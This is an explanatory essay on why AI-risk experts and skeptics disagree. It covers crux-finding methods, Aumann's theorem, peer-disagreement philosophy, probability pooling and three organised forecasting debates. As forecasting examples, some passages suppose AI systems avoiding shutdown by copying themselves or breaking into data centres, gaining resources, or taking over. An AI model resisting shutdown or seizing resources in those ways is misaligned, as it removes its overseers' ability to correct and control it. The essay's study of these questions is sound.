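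The test looked at differences among a model's own forecasts, not disputes between people, and it counted every crux equally, however little it would have moved the forecast. It also relied mostly on small models. CruxBench, a separate benchmark, scores the cruxes that models name by how far the answers move a prediction market. Reber and colleagues report that its strongest model scored 0.016 bits, against 0.007 for picking a moment at random. When using a model to search for cruxes, it is therefore better to have it write many forecasts and compare them than just to ask it for a list.

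### Double crux

Two people can look for cruxes in conversation without calculating anything. Double crux, a technique that Duncan Sabien described in 2017, comes from the workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. Each person asks what they would have to stop believing to change their mind about the main claim. They compare answers until they find a statement they disagree on that would change either person's mind about the main claim if they were wrong about it. They then discuss that statement, which ought to be easier to check. If it isn't, they repeat the process.

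Alice and Bob's economic explosion is an ideal double crux. Most real double cruxes will be weaker, because people rarely hold a belief for a single reason. If someone has five separate reasons to think AI is dangerous, losing one may hardly change their mind.

The debate project offers indirect evidence about double crux. Its moderators ran about 35 one-hour calls using a similar method, in which a skeptic and a concerned participant summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes together. The calls helped produce the list of candidate cruxes, and both sides could describe the other's arguments well. Yet for the median pair, even the best question was expected to remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement. This suggests that strong double cruxes about AI risk are rare, at least among questions due to be answered by 2030. The project can't show how well the technique works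 in general, because it had no comparison group that talked without using it.

### Running a search

Two people or groups could combine these methods as follows:

1. Each side writes down its probability for the main question and its reasons, then summarises the other side's reasons until the other side accepts the summary.
2. Both list events that could happen within a few years and would change their estimates. McCaslin and colleagues found that people tend to suggest dramatic, improbable events, so it helps to ask for duller ones with at least a 10% chance.
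3. They turn the best ideas into questions with a threshold, a date and a judge whom both accept.
4. Each person privately gives three numbers for each question: the chance of a "yes", and the probability of catastrophe after a "yes" and after a "no".
5. Someone checks that each person's numbers average back, then calculates VOI for each person and VOD for the pair.
6. They keep the best convergent cruxes and record now what each will conclude from either answer. They also discuss the divergent ones, which reveal where the same news would mean different things to them.

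In step 4, the estimates should reflect everything a person would learn from the answer, not only what the event itself would cause. Someone could support a new safety law and still be more worried after learning that it had passed, because its passage might mean that something frightening had happened first.

Incoherent numbers are the easiest fault to catch. Suppose Lena puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the chance of some event at 30%, and says she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 20% if the event happened. The chance of both happening is then 0.3 × 20% = 6%, which is more than her total, so her estimate after a "no" would have to be negative. She must raise her total or lower one of the other numbers. McCaslin and colleagues found that even skilled forecasters often made this mistake at first. The check works only on one person's answers, not on group medians. On a ten-minute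 version of the evaluator question, the concerned group's medians were 20% after a "yes" and 12% after a "no", both below its starting 25%, which is possible because each median can come from a different person.

Even when the probabilities are consistent, a vaguely worded question can leave the two sides forecasting different events. A model that "avoids being shut down" might keep spare copies with several cloud companies, or it might break into a guarded data centre, which is far harder. A worried person may picture the break-in and a skeptic the spare copies. Asking both to describe the mildest case that would count as a "yes" reveals the difference. Letting one side choose the judge causes a similar problem, because the other side may not trust the verdict.

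A subject may still be worth keeping even if a question about it would change nobody's estimate. Both groups in the debate project cared whether AI systems would develop dangerous sub-goals, such as gaining resources. But a question about whether there would be four peer-reviewed demonstrations of such goals had no value to the median member of either group, partly because some participants thought researchers could produce them easily. The evaluator question was on much the same subject but set a harder test, and it became the best convergent crux.

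## How far each side should move towards the other

Resolving even the best crux that the 2023 debate project found would leave most of the disagreement in place. But a concerned researcher who puts the risk at 20% already knows that intelligent, well-informed people put it at 0.12%, and those people know about the 20%. Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about whether knowing the other side's estimate should, by itself, change either number.

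### Aumann's agreement theorem

The game theorist Robert Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people can't knowingly hold different probabilities for the same event if they meet two conditions:

- They have a common prior, meaning that they would give the same probabilities if they had the same information.
- Their current estimates are common knowledge. Each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

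In one of his examples, two people have a coin that may be biased, and at first they consider every degree of bias equally probable. One tosses it privately, gets heads, and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and says 1/3. Each can infer the other's result from these numbers, so both move to 1/2.

The second condition requires more than knowing the other person's probability. In another of Aumann's examples, with names and a catastrophe added here, the world is in one of four equally probable states.

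| State | Catastrophe? | What Vera would know | What Tom would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | It is 1 or 2 | It is 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | No | It is 1 or 2 | It is 1, 2 or 3 |
| 3 | No | It is 3 or 4 | It is 1, 2 or 3 |
| 4 | Yes | It is 3 or 4 | It is 4 |

Suppose the true state is 1. Vera puts the chance of catastrophe at 1/2 and Tom puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, but they still disagree. Their estimates aren't common knowledge, because Tom can't rule out state 3, in which Vera wouldn't know whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1.

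The disagreement disappears if they talk. Tom announces 1/3, which rules out state 4. Vera then repeats her 1/2. In state 3 she would have dropped to 0 on hearing Tom, so he can rule out that state too and moves to 1/2.

The general proof is similar. It starts with the set of states that Vera and Tom commonly know they are in. Vera's estimate is the same in every state in that set, so it must equal the probability of catastrophe across the whole set. The same is true of Tom's estimate. Because they have a common prior, that probability is the same for both of them, so their estimates must match.

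### Which conditions fail between AI experts

*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) argues that if two people met the conditions, neither could predict whether the other's next estimate would be above or below their own last one. In the AI dispute almost anyone can predict that a concerned person's next estimate will be higher than a skeptic's last one, which is a sign that the two sides don't meet the conditions.

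Too little discussion probably doesn't explain the remaining disagreement. Cowen and Hanson cite a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about two ideal reasoners with a common prior. In it, after the reasoners exchange about a thousand bits, roughly the content of a short text message, there is less than a 10% chance that they still differ by more than 10 percentage points. The groups in the debate project differed by 20 points after eight weeks.

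The assumption of a common prior fails more obviously, since the two sides started from different precedents. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi's view that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. He concedes that his theorem could count against this view, because people who respect each other do disagree, but adds that they may suspect each other of systematic bias.

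Such suspicions matter even between people who share a prior. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof. It must be common knowledge:

1. which prior the two people share;
2. that both update by Bayes' rule;
3. that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it;
4. that both update only on true claims.

Lederman constructs cases in which weakening any one of these assumptions lets people with a common prior knowingly disagree. The second assumption is doubtful for AI experts. Many skeptics distrust the long theoretical arguments that the concerned side relies on, so they don't assume that the other side has updated correctly.

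Cowen and Hanson argue that small doubts of this kind can justify only small differences. If Vera thinks there is a 2% chance that Tom is dishonest or that she misheard him, that doubt can't explain a 20-point gap. Lederman's cases show that disagreement is possible, but not how wide it could become. If a concerned expert and a skeptic both claim to be rational, they must therefore either think they started from substantially different assumptions or seriously doubt each other's reasoning.

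### Three answers from philosophy

Philosophers have studied how two people should respond to a disagreement when they have the same evidence and neither seems better at judging it. The best-known answer is the equal weight view, which Elga (2006) defends in *Reflection and Disagreement*. He argues that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own, where a peer is someone you consider as likely as yourself to be right if the two of you disagree.

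In his main argument, Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of close horse races and never learn the results. If one friend were entitled to be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after many disagreements that friend could conclude that the other had made most of the mistakes and was the worse judge. Elga calls this absurd, because the friend has only compared their two sets of answers.

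Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches a similar conclusion using the example of a restaurant bill. You and a friend with an equally good record at mental arithmetic both work out each person's share. You get $43 and your friend gets $45, and both of you should become much less confident. If your friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, you could reasonably stay with $43, because you have checked your answer in a far more reliable way and have no reason to think your friend has. Christensen's rule is that you must judge who probably made the mistake without relying on the disputed reasoning.

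Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the original evidence. Suppose one person gives a hypothesis 80%, the other gives it 20%, and the evidence supports 20%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, although only one of them made a mistake. If two people say 70% and 90% when the evidence supports 30%, both should move to 80% and would be reasonable in doing so.

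Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, counts both the original evidence and the fact that a peer read it differently. A mathematician with a valid proof should lose some confidence if a respected colleague rejects it, but the proof is still evidence for the theorem. As more peers judge the question independently, their combined opinion counts for more, until it outweighs almost any argument.

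Steadfast views allow someone to keep their estimate, or stay close to it, after learning about the disagreement. One reason is that the same evidence might permit a range of reasonable estimates. Christensen replies with an example of two doctors choosing between two diagnoses, each giving 65% to a different one and 35% to the other. If one doctor admits that her colleague's reading is just as reasonable as hers, she can hardly put the patient through an excruciating treatment just because she happens to hold her own. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* on the subject warns that steadfast views risk becoming dogmatic.

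Another problem for the equal weight view is that anyone who believes it must lower their confidence in it, because many philosophers reject it, as Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. Christensen said in an interview with 3:16 AM that he was less confident in the view because good philosophers reject it, though probably still more confident than the view allows.

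### Who counts as a peer on AI

Elga's view requires less compromise than it first seems to. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable on abortion as she is herself, and needn't treat her as a peer. If Ann tried to set aside her views on all these issues, she would have too little left to judge Beth's reliability at all.

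The AI dispute has a similar structure. A concerned researcher who thinks a skeptic is wrong about how hard AI is to control, how well institutions respond and how far to trust theoretical arguments will not regard the skeptic as a peer on extinction risk, and the skeptic can dismiss the researcher in the same way. Under this view, people should listen most to those who already agree with them on related questions, which does little to narrow a dispute between camps.

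Christensen's rule suggests looking for evidence of reliability outside the dispute. The XPT provides some, since its superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on short-term questions. Someone who knew only that would have to treat a member of either group as a peer. A skeptic or a concerned expert can still object that short-term accuracy doesn't carry over to forecasts about extinction, but the objection applies equally to both groups.

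On Kelly's view, how far someone should move when others disagree depends on how strong their own evidence is. Someone with a mathematical proof can keep their view despite a good deal of dissent. Nobody has anything like a proof about AI catastrophe, so the opinions of well-informed people should count for a lot if they formed them independently.

People on the same side of a disagreement often did not reach their views independently. Suppose nine people, each right 70% of the time about yes-or-no questions, split six to three on a claim that had seemed as likely as not. If all nine judged independently, the odds that the majority is right are (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1. If the six took their view from the same book and the three worked alone, the six would count as one judgement against three, and the odds would favour the minority by (7/3)², or about 5 to 1. AI safety researchers share forums,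 employers and reading lists, while superforecasters share training and a habit of starting from how often similar things have happened. Counting the people in either camp therefore overstates how much their agreement proves.

### Do people disagree because they overrate themselves?

Cowen and Hanson suspect that vanity causes most lasting disagreements. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Chance influences, such as how someone first heard about a subject, push people towards different opinions. Each person then discounts the others' opinions, thinking their own reasoning is better. People readily criticise this habit in others, so Cowen and Hanson call such disagreements dishonest. By this they mean that people break a standard they expect others to meet, not that anyone is lying.

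Cowen and Hanson support this with a rough calculation. Suppose one in 10,000 people sought only the truth and understood the theory of disagreement. If two billion people each had 100 long conversations, about 1,000 pairs of such people would have met and stopped disagreeing. Cowen and Hanson knew of no such pair, except perhaps among cults or fans. This is weak evidence, because nobody has searched for such pairs and two people who quietly agree attract little attention.

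Another reply is that people can disagree without either overrating themselves, as in Lederman's cases. Kelly could add that a person who has in fact judged the evidence better is entitled to some extra confidence.

Even if Cowen and Hanson are right, their argument doesn't show which side should move. Safety researchers' careers depend on the risk being real, and AI executives' fortunes depend on it being small. The suggested signs of self-deception include self-interest, strong emotion and unwillingness to consider opposing arguments, and Cowen and Hanson admit that people will emphasise whichever signs count against their opponents. The argument is more useful for checking one's own estimate. If a skeptic at 0.12% gives even a 5% chance that the concerned side has judged the risk correctly, and takes their 20% as the right figure in that case, her estimate becomes (0.05 × 20%) + (0.95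 × 0.12%) = 1.1%. A concerned person who gives the skeptics the same 5% chance moves only from 20% to 19%.

### The arithmetic of compromise

Two people who decide to meet halfway must still decide where halfway is. Pooling rules answer this by combining several probabilities into one. Two common rules are:

plain average = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

geometric mean of odds = √(odds₁ × odds₂)

The plain average of the debate project's two final medians is (20% + 0.12%) / 2 = 10.1%. The geometric mean of their odds is √(0.25 × 0.0012) = 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%. With 8.3 billion people alive, the plain average implies about 835 million expected deaths and the geometric mean about 141 million.

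The plain average is halfway between the two sides in percentage points, but it requires very unequal changes of mind. The concerned side's odds fall by a factor of 2.2, while the skeptics' odds rise by a factor of 93. The geometric mean of the odds is halfway on the log-odds scale. Each side's odds then change by a factor of 14, which means each side treats the other's opinion as equally strong evidence.

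| Two estimates | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 30% | 29% |
| 20% and 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% and 0.00012% | 10.0% | 0.05% |
| 20% and 0% | 10% | 0% |

The choice makes little difference in the first row but a large difference when one estimate is tiny, because the plain average of two numbers is never less than half the larger one. The skeptic's estimate is a thousand times lower in the third row than in the second, yet the average barely changes.

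Each rule has a property the other lacks. With the plain average, the averages for separate routes to catastrophe add up to the average of the totals. Suppose the concerned side's 20% consists of 19% for an AI takeover and 1% for misuse, and the skeptics' 0.12% consists of 0.02% for a takeover and 0.10% for misuse. The averages for the two routes are 9.51% and 0.55%, which add up to 10.06%, the same as the average of the totals. Taking the geometric mean for each route and adding the results gives 1.0%, while the geometric mean of the totals is 1.7%, so the answer depends on how finely the question is divided.

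Pooling estimates with the geometric mean of odds gives the same result before or after a Bayesian update. If both sides see a warning sign and agree that its likelihood ratio is 4, their estimates rise to 50% and 0.48%, and the pooled estimate is 6.5% in either order. The plain average is 25% if they update first and 31% if they pool first.

The better rule depends on why the two sides differ. If one side has the right model of AI and nobody can tell which, the plain average is appropriate, for the same reason that Farah averaged her two models. If both have read the same evidence and made errors that could multiply or divide the true odds, the geometric mean of their odds makes more sense. For a yes-or-no event, this gives the same result as the logarithmic pooling that Lohn suggests. The dispute about AI seems to involve both kinds of difference, so 10.1% (the average) and 1.7% (the geometric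 mean) are both defensible. Either figure justifies a policy worth adopting at any risk above 1%, but only the average justifies one with a threshold of 5%.

### Zeros and extremes

A single answer of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean 0%, even if ninety-nine other people answer 20%, because one zero makes the whole product zero. Analysts sometimes replace the zero with a small number, but their choice of number can then determine the result. If nine people answer 20% and one answers 0%, replacing the zero with one in a million gives a pooled estimate of 6.7%, while replacing it with one in a quadrillion gives 0.9%. It is better to ask the person which small number they mean, and to report the zero separately if they won't say.

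Pooled estimates can also be too close to 50%. Suppose both of Aumann's coin tossers had got heads. Each would say 2/3, and either pooling rule would give 2/3, but two heads support 3/4. To correct for this, some analysts "extremize" a pooled estimate, which means moving it towards 0% or 100% by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. A power of 1.5 changes the pooled 1.7% to 0.23%, and a power of 2 changes it to 0.03%, which is lower than either side's estimate.

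The case for extremizing is strongest when forecasters have separate evidence that points the same way. AI experts share most of theirs, and they don't agree on which way it points. Extremizing also assumes that evidence moved people away from 50%, which is an odd place to start for an event that has never happened. If two people have a common starting point and independent evidence, their combined odds are:

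combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ / starting odds

If both people started from a probability of 50%, their estimates of 20% and 0.12% combine to 0.03%. If they started from 0.1%, the same estimates combine to 23%, because the concerned person must have seen strong evidence of danger, while the skeptic saw almost no evidence either way. Extremizing could therefore push the estimate in the wrong direction. An organiser could test which extremizing power works best on questions that resolve every month, but nobody can do that for extinction.

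### What a panel should publish

In the XPT, estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 differed much more within each group than between the groups' medians, which were 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly 0%. At least a tenth of the superforecasters gave estimates below the 0.00002% in Thorstad's review of Carlsmith's report. The 29 AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly from about 0.1% to near certainty, apart from two that were far lower. Their estimates for extinction by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

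The geometric mean of the two medians' odds is 1.1%. That figure would conceal the people near certainty as well as those who thought extinction practically impossible. Ten invented answers show how a pooled figure can also hide two clusters:

0%, 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 8%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%

The panel's average estimate is 11.9% and the median is 4.25%. The geometric mean of the odds is 0%, or 1.8% without the person who answered zero. Nobody on the panel gave an estimate between 0.5% and 8%, yet two of these four summaries fall there. A headline figure of 1.8% could equally describe a panel whose members all gave that estimate.

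A panel should therefore publish:

- every answer, without names, on a log-odds chart;
- the median and the middle half of the answers for each group it recruited;
- the number of people who answered 0% or 100%;
- the results of at least two pooling rules, with their names, if it pools the answers at all;
- what its members have in common, such as employers, training and sources, so that readers can judge how independent they are.

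An accurate headline for the ten answers above would say that half the panel put the risk at 0.5% or less and the other half put it at 8% or more.

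## Organised debates between the two sides

Pooling rules combine people's existing estimates, while organised debates try to change them by exposing people to each other's arguments. Three large projects have tried this with AI risk. The first two recruited people who disagreed. The third was a Delphi study, which collected anonymous opinions from specialists and showed each of them what the others had said.

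| | XPT | Adversarial collaboration | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | June to October 2022 | April and May 2023 | September to November 2025 |
| Participants | 169 experts and superforecasters | 11 concerned, 11 skeptical | 272 AI risk specialists |
| Contact | Written discussion in teams | Online forum and one-to-one calls | Anonymous comments between rounds |
| Subject | Many global risks, including AI | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 24 AI risks up to 2030 |
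| Dropout | 51% of experts, 19% of superforecasters | None reported | 21% |
| Movement | Few people changed their minds | Medians went from 25% to 20% and from 0.10% to 0.12% | No published measure |

### The 2022 tournament

According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the XPT had four stages and paid participants both for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's work.

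Karger and colleagues report that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The AI experts' median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 did fall from 6% to 3%, towards the superforecasters' 0.38%, but about half the experts left during the tournament, which may explain some of the fall. For example, if five of ten experts say 10% and the other five say 1%, the median is 5.5%. If the five who said 10% leave, the median drops to 1% even though nobody has changed their mind.

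The Forecasting Research Institute announced that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement about AI may come from different views of how fragile the world is in general.

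Several participants described their experience in the comments on that announcement. One had often changed their mind in conversation but wasn't sure they had ever done so in a comment thread, and wanted to set up calls throughout the tournament. Another remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then forgetting the details before teammates gave feedback, which usually took more than a week. This participant's team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. A third thought experts were biased towards high estimates and superforecasters towards low ones, and wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness".

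Peter McCluskey, a participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, was unprepared to argue with people who considered recent AI progress hype. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people held this view. He also did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although the organisers say their experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories.

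### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Critics of the XPT suggested that its participants had spent too little time on AI, or had never heard the case for concern made well. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the 2023 project partly to test these complaints. In an adversarial collaboration, each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

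The skeptics came from the XPT, where they had put the risk of AI-caused extinction below 1% and given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

The skeptics read Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century, and most attended three question sessions with specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. The two groups debated each other on a forum, where moderators stepped in if an exchange became combative. Each participant also had a call every two weeks with someone from the other side. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

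| | Concerned, start | Concerned, end | Skeptical, start | Skeptical, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Lowest | 4% | 2.4% | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |
| Highest | 65% | 55% | 3% | 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, and the ratio of their odds fell from 333 to 208. Nearly all the change in percentage points came from the concerned side. The skeptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who raised an estimate only to correct a typing error.

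Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the debate seems to have caused little of this change. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six gave this growing attention as a reason for lowering their estimates, which fell from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. These drops total 38 points, or roughly three quarters of the group's combined fall of about 51 points (a mean of 4.6 points across 11 people).

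Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another now thought that an AI takeover was more likely to stop short of an existential catastrophe, which changed the estimate without necessarily making that person more optimistic about the future. The third gave no reason.

### Four explanations tested

Rosenberg and colleagues used the project to examine four possible reasons for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against one of them, that the two sides had not engaged with each other or did not understand each other's arguments. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the two sides' lists mostly matched. Concerned participants knew that skeptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard and that theory without real examples deserves little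 weight. Skeptics knew that the other side pointed to fast progress, the difficulty of alignment and commercial pressure to be careless. One skeptic, writing as an exasperated opponent, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

The skeptics' version of the concerned group's case did not fully match the group's own. Concerned participants argued that survival would require many things to go right, which is the idea behind Soares's proposal to list the conditions for survival, but the skeptics left this argument out. They also put more weight than the concerned group did on a precautionary argument, that people should prepare for extreme dangers even if they are unlikely. Some participants said that the other side still misunderstood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied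 with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied.

The project also tested the skeptics' understanding more thoroughly than the other side's. The skeptics had extra reading and sessions with experts, and they put in more than twice as many hours. Their views changed only slightly, which is good evidence that exposure to the case for concern does not by itself persuade people like them. It is weaker evidence about how 80 hours with the skeptics' case would affect a safety researcher's views.

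A second possible explanation, that the sides expected different things to happen by 2030, appeared to explain little of the disagreement. Their estimates of the risk mostly still differed when they assumed the same near-term events, and the best question they found was expected to remove only about 5% of the gap for the median pair.

The evidence was stronger for the third explanation, that the two sides disagree about the longer term. They came much closer to agreeing when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms. They differed on when AI would far surpass humans in every relevant area and how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction. They also disagreed about whether killing everyone would still be hard for a very advanced AI, and about how well society would respond.

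The fourth explanation was that their disagreement about AI reflects broader differences in how they see the world. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and was readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. This explanation fits the XPT, where people who gave higher estimates for one risk tended to give higher estimates for others. But it relies largely on the reasons people gave, and someone can settle on a probability first and find a world view to support it afterwards.

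The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project in December 2025, under the title *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*.

### The Delphi study

In the Delphi method, which dates from the mid-twentieth century, the experts have no direct contact with each other. They answer a questionnaire and explain their answers. Organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and each expert can revise their answers. The process repeats until the organisers stop it or the answers settle. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group by reputation, and lets an expert who misread a definition correct the mistake without embarrassment.

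*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports a study with three monthly rounds, starting in September 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would adopt sensible, cost-effective safeguards. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers, along with the other experts' comments and summaries of those comments.

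The organisers defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion of financial loss, or comparable harm of another kind, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot, because some AI risks may already cost more than that each year.

| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophe by 2030 | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
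| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with people's | 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures don't give the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. If the 18 risks that the panel put at 10% or more were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 85%. But a single event, such as a cyberattack by a dangerous AI system, could count under several of these risks, so the true chance could be far lower.

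The study does not report how much the experts' estimates of catastrophe converged between rounds. A simple measure would be the width of the range containing the middle half of the answers. If that range ran from 5% to 30% in the first round and from 10% to 25% in the third, it would have narrowed by 40%. The data are public, so other researchers could calculate this, though they would need to compare the same people in each round.

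Even a large fall in the spread would be hard to interpret. The questionnaire automatically filled in each expert's earlier answers in later rounds. This saved time, but an unchanged answer could mean that the expert had either considered and rejected the other views or just clicked past the question.

At the end of the Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, particularly for risks with no historical record. The paper concludes that the Delphi method exposes such disagreements without resolving them, and suggests that adversarial collaboration might do better. The results of the 2023 project give limited support to that suggestion.

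In the written comments, one expert explained that they had raised their rating of governments' responsibility for biased AI after further reflection because only governments can set binding standards. Another asked whether "harm" meant all the damage an AI system does or only the damage beyond what would have happened without it. Experts who interpret the word differently could give very different probabilities while expecting the same events, and the comments give the organisers a chance to notice this.

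The organisers looked for specialists in AI risk rather than people from two opposing sides, so the panel can't show how far apart the concerned and the skeptics are. Some of the specialists volunteered, and the organisers acknowledge that such people may worry more than other experts do. Of the 826 people they invited by email or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey.

### Why so few people moved

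Participants in adversarial collaborations commonly keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars in various fields whether their own projects had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely gave up their original theories, but many better understood when each theory applied. Compared with these projects, the AI project's failure was not unusual.

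Comment threads and dropout probably made the XPT less productive, and participants' complaints about slow replies and unknown teammates are believable. These problems can't be the main reason the two sides didn't converge, because the 2023 project added calls, focused on one subject and reported no dropout, and its two sides still barely converged. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the organisers chose skeptics whose forecasts had stayed below 1% in the XPT, and so may have picked some of the people least likely to change their minds.

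Different starting assumptions explain more of the disagreement. If both sides interpret a piece of evidence in the same way, it leaves the ratio of their odds unchanged. Someone who expects the world to change slowly and someone who expects AI to treat people as people treated mammoths can therefore discuss the same news for months, update correctly and remain equally far apart in odds. To narrow the gap, they would need to discuss their assumptions, such as which past events resemble the arrival of advanced AI.

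The two sides also trust long arguments to different degrees, which matters because a debate consists mostly of arguments. The skeptics said they would take more notice of real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, which a debate can't provide. But distrust of long arguments would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap by itself. Suppose catastrophe has a 40% chance if a certain long argument is sound and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. Someone who gives the argument a 50% chance of being sound should estimate the risk at about 20%. To arrive at 0.12%, a skeptic would have to give it only a 1 in 2,000 chance. Even a 2% chance would raise the estimate to 0.9%. Most skeptics probably have other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone even if the argument is sound.

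Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have been looking for confirmation of what they already believed, which would make the lack of movement in their forecasts less puzzling than if they were weighing evidence carefully. People don't expect to be embarrassed by a forecast for 2100 if it turns out to be wrong. In support of this explanation, Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

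The first of these findings can be read innocently, since someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI to arrive after 2030 would also give extreme forecasts only for later dates. The second is harder to explain innocently, and it resembles McCluskey's account of forgetting that informed people disagreed with him. Neither finding shows whether the believers are wrong, and experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

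Group loyalty is plausible but harder to establish. In 2023, both sides gave weight to changes of mind among people they trusted, but that needn't be loyalty. Participants also didn't gather around a number their side could defend, as they might have if loyalty had been the main influence. The concerned group's final estimates ran from 2.4% to 55%, and the skeptics split almost evenly between raising and lowering theirs. The lowest final estimate in the concerned group was only 0.4 percentage points above the highest among the skeptics.

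Some of the stability may also have been reasonable. The skeptics had already spent months on these questions in the XPT. People who have already taken the main arguments into account shouldn't expect hearing them again to move their estimates in any particular direction.

### How to run the next one

The largest gap in all three designs is that they lack a comparison group. An organiser could recruit similar people, pay them to study and forecast alone for the same eight weeks, and subtract the change in their forecasts from the change in the debaters' forecasts. If the mean in a concerned comparison group had fallen by 3.5 points in the spring of 2023, the debate would account for only about 1.1 points of the 4.6-point fall in the participants' mean. Without such a group, an organiser has to rely on people's own accounts of why they changed their forecasts.

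The participants' complaints suggest cheaper improvements:

- teams of three to five people who know who they are talking to;
- calls early on, with written summaries afterwards;
- a deadline of a day or two for replying to a question;
- fewer topics, with experts working only on those they know;
- part of the payment held back until the final forecast, to reduce dropout.

Both sides should also prepare the same amount. For every essay skeptics read on the dangers of AI, concerned participants could read one on why past predictions of sudden change failed, and then question a good forecaster about it. Before the debate, a moderator could sort the disagreements into the four kinds that Koçak and colleagues use: definitions, facts, causes and values. If participants first spend an hour discussing whether an AI takeover with survivors counts as a catastrophe, they may avoid several weeks of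 argument about how likely a catastrophe is.

The organiser should publish each person's first and last estimates, without names, and calculate any change in the medians only from people who gave both. In a Delphi study, the organiser should therefore publish the spread of estimates after every round and ask people to enter each answer afresh.

### Telling understanding from social pressure

When participants summarise an opponent's view, the people judging the summaries should not know who wrote them. Suppose ten skeptics and ten concerned participants each write the case for concern, and a concerned judge who hasn't seen the texts before has to say which side wrote each one. A judge who guessed would get about ten of the 20 right, and 15 or more only about 2% of the time. A judge who gets 17 right has found something that the skeptics' versions lack, and the organiser can ask what it is.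 The organiser should then repeat the test with both sides writing the skeptical case and a skeptic judging.

People can understand an argument without accepting it, so the organiser also needs to check why their estimates change. Suppose Joel puts the risk at 10%, based on a 20% chance that AI systems seek power on a large scale and a 50% chance that people then fail to stop them. During a call, he lowers his estimate to 4%. If he has learned something about how companies can shut down their systems, he should be able to say which step changed. Lowering the second figure to 20% would give 4%. If neither figure has changed, he has probably lowered his total to be agreeable.

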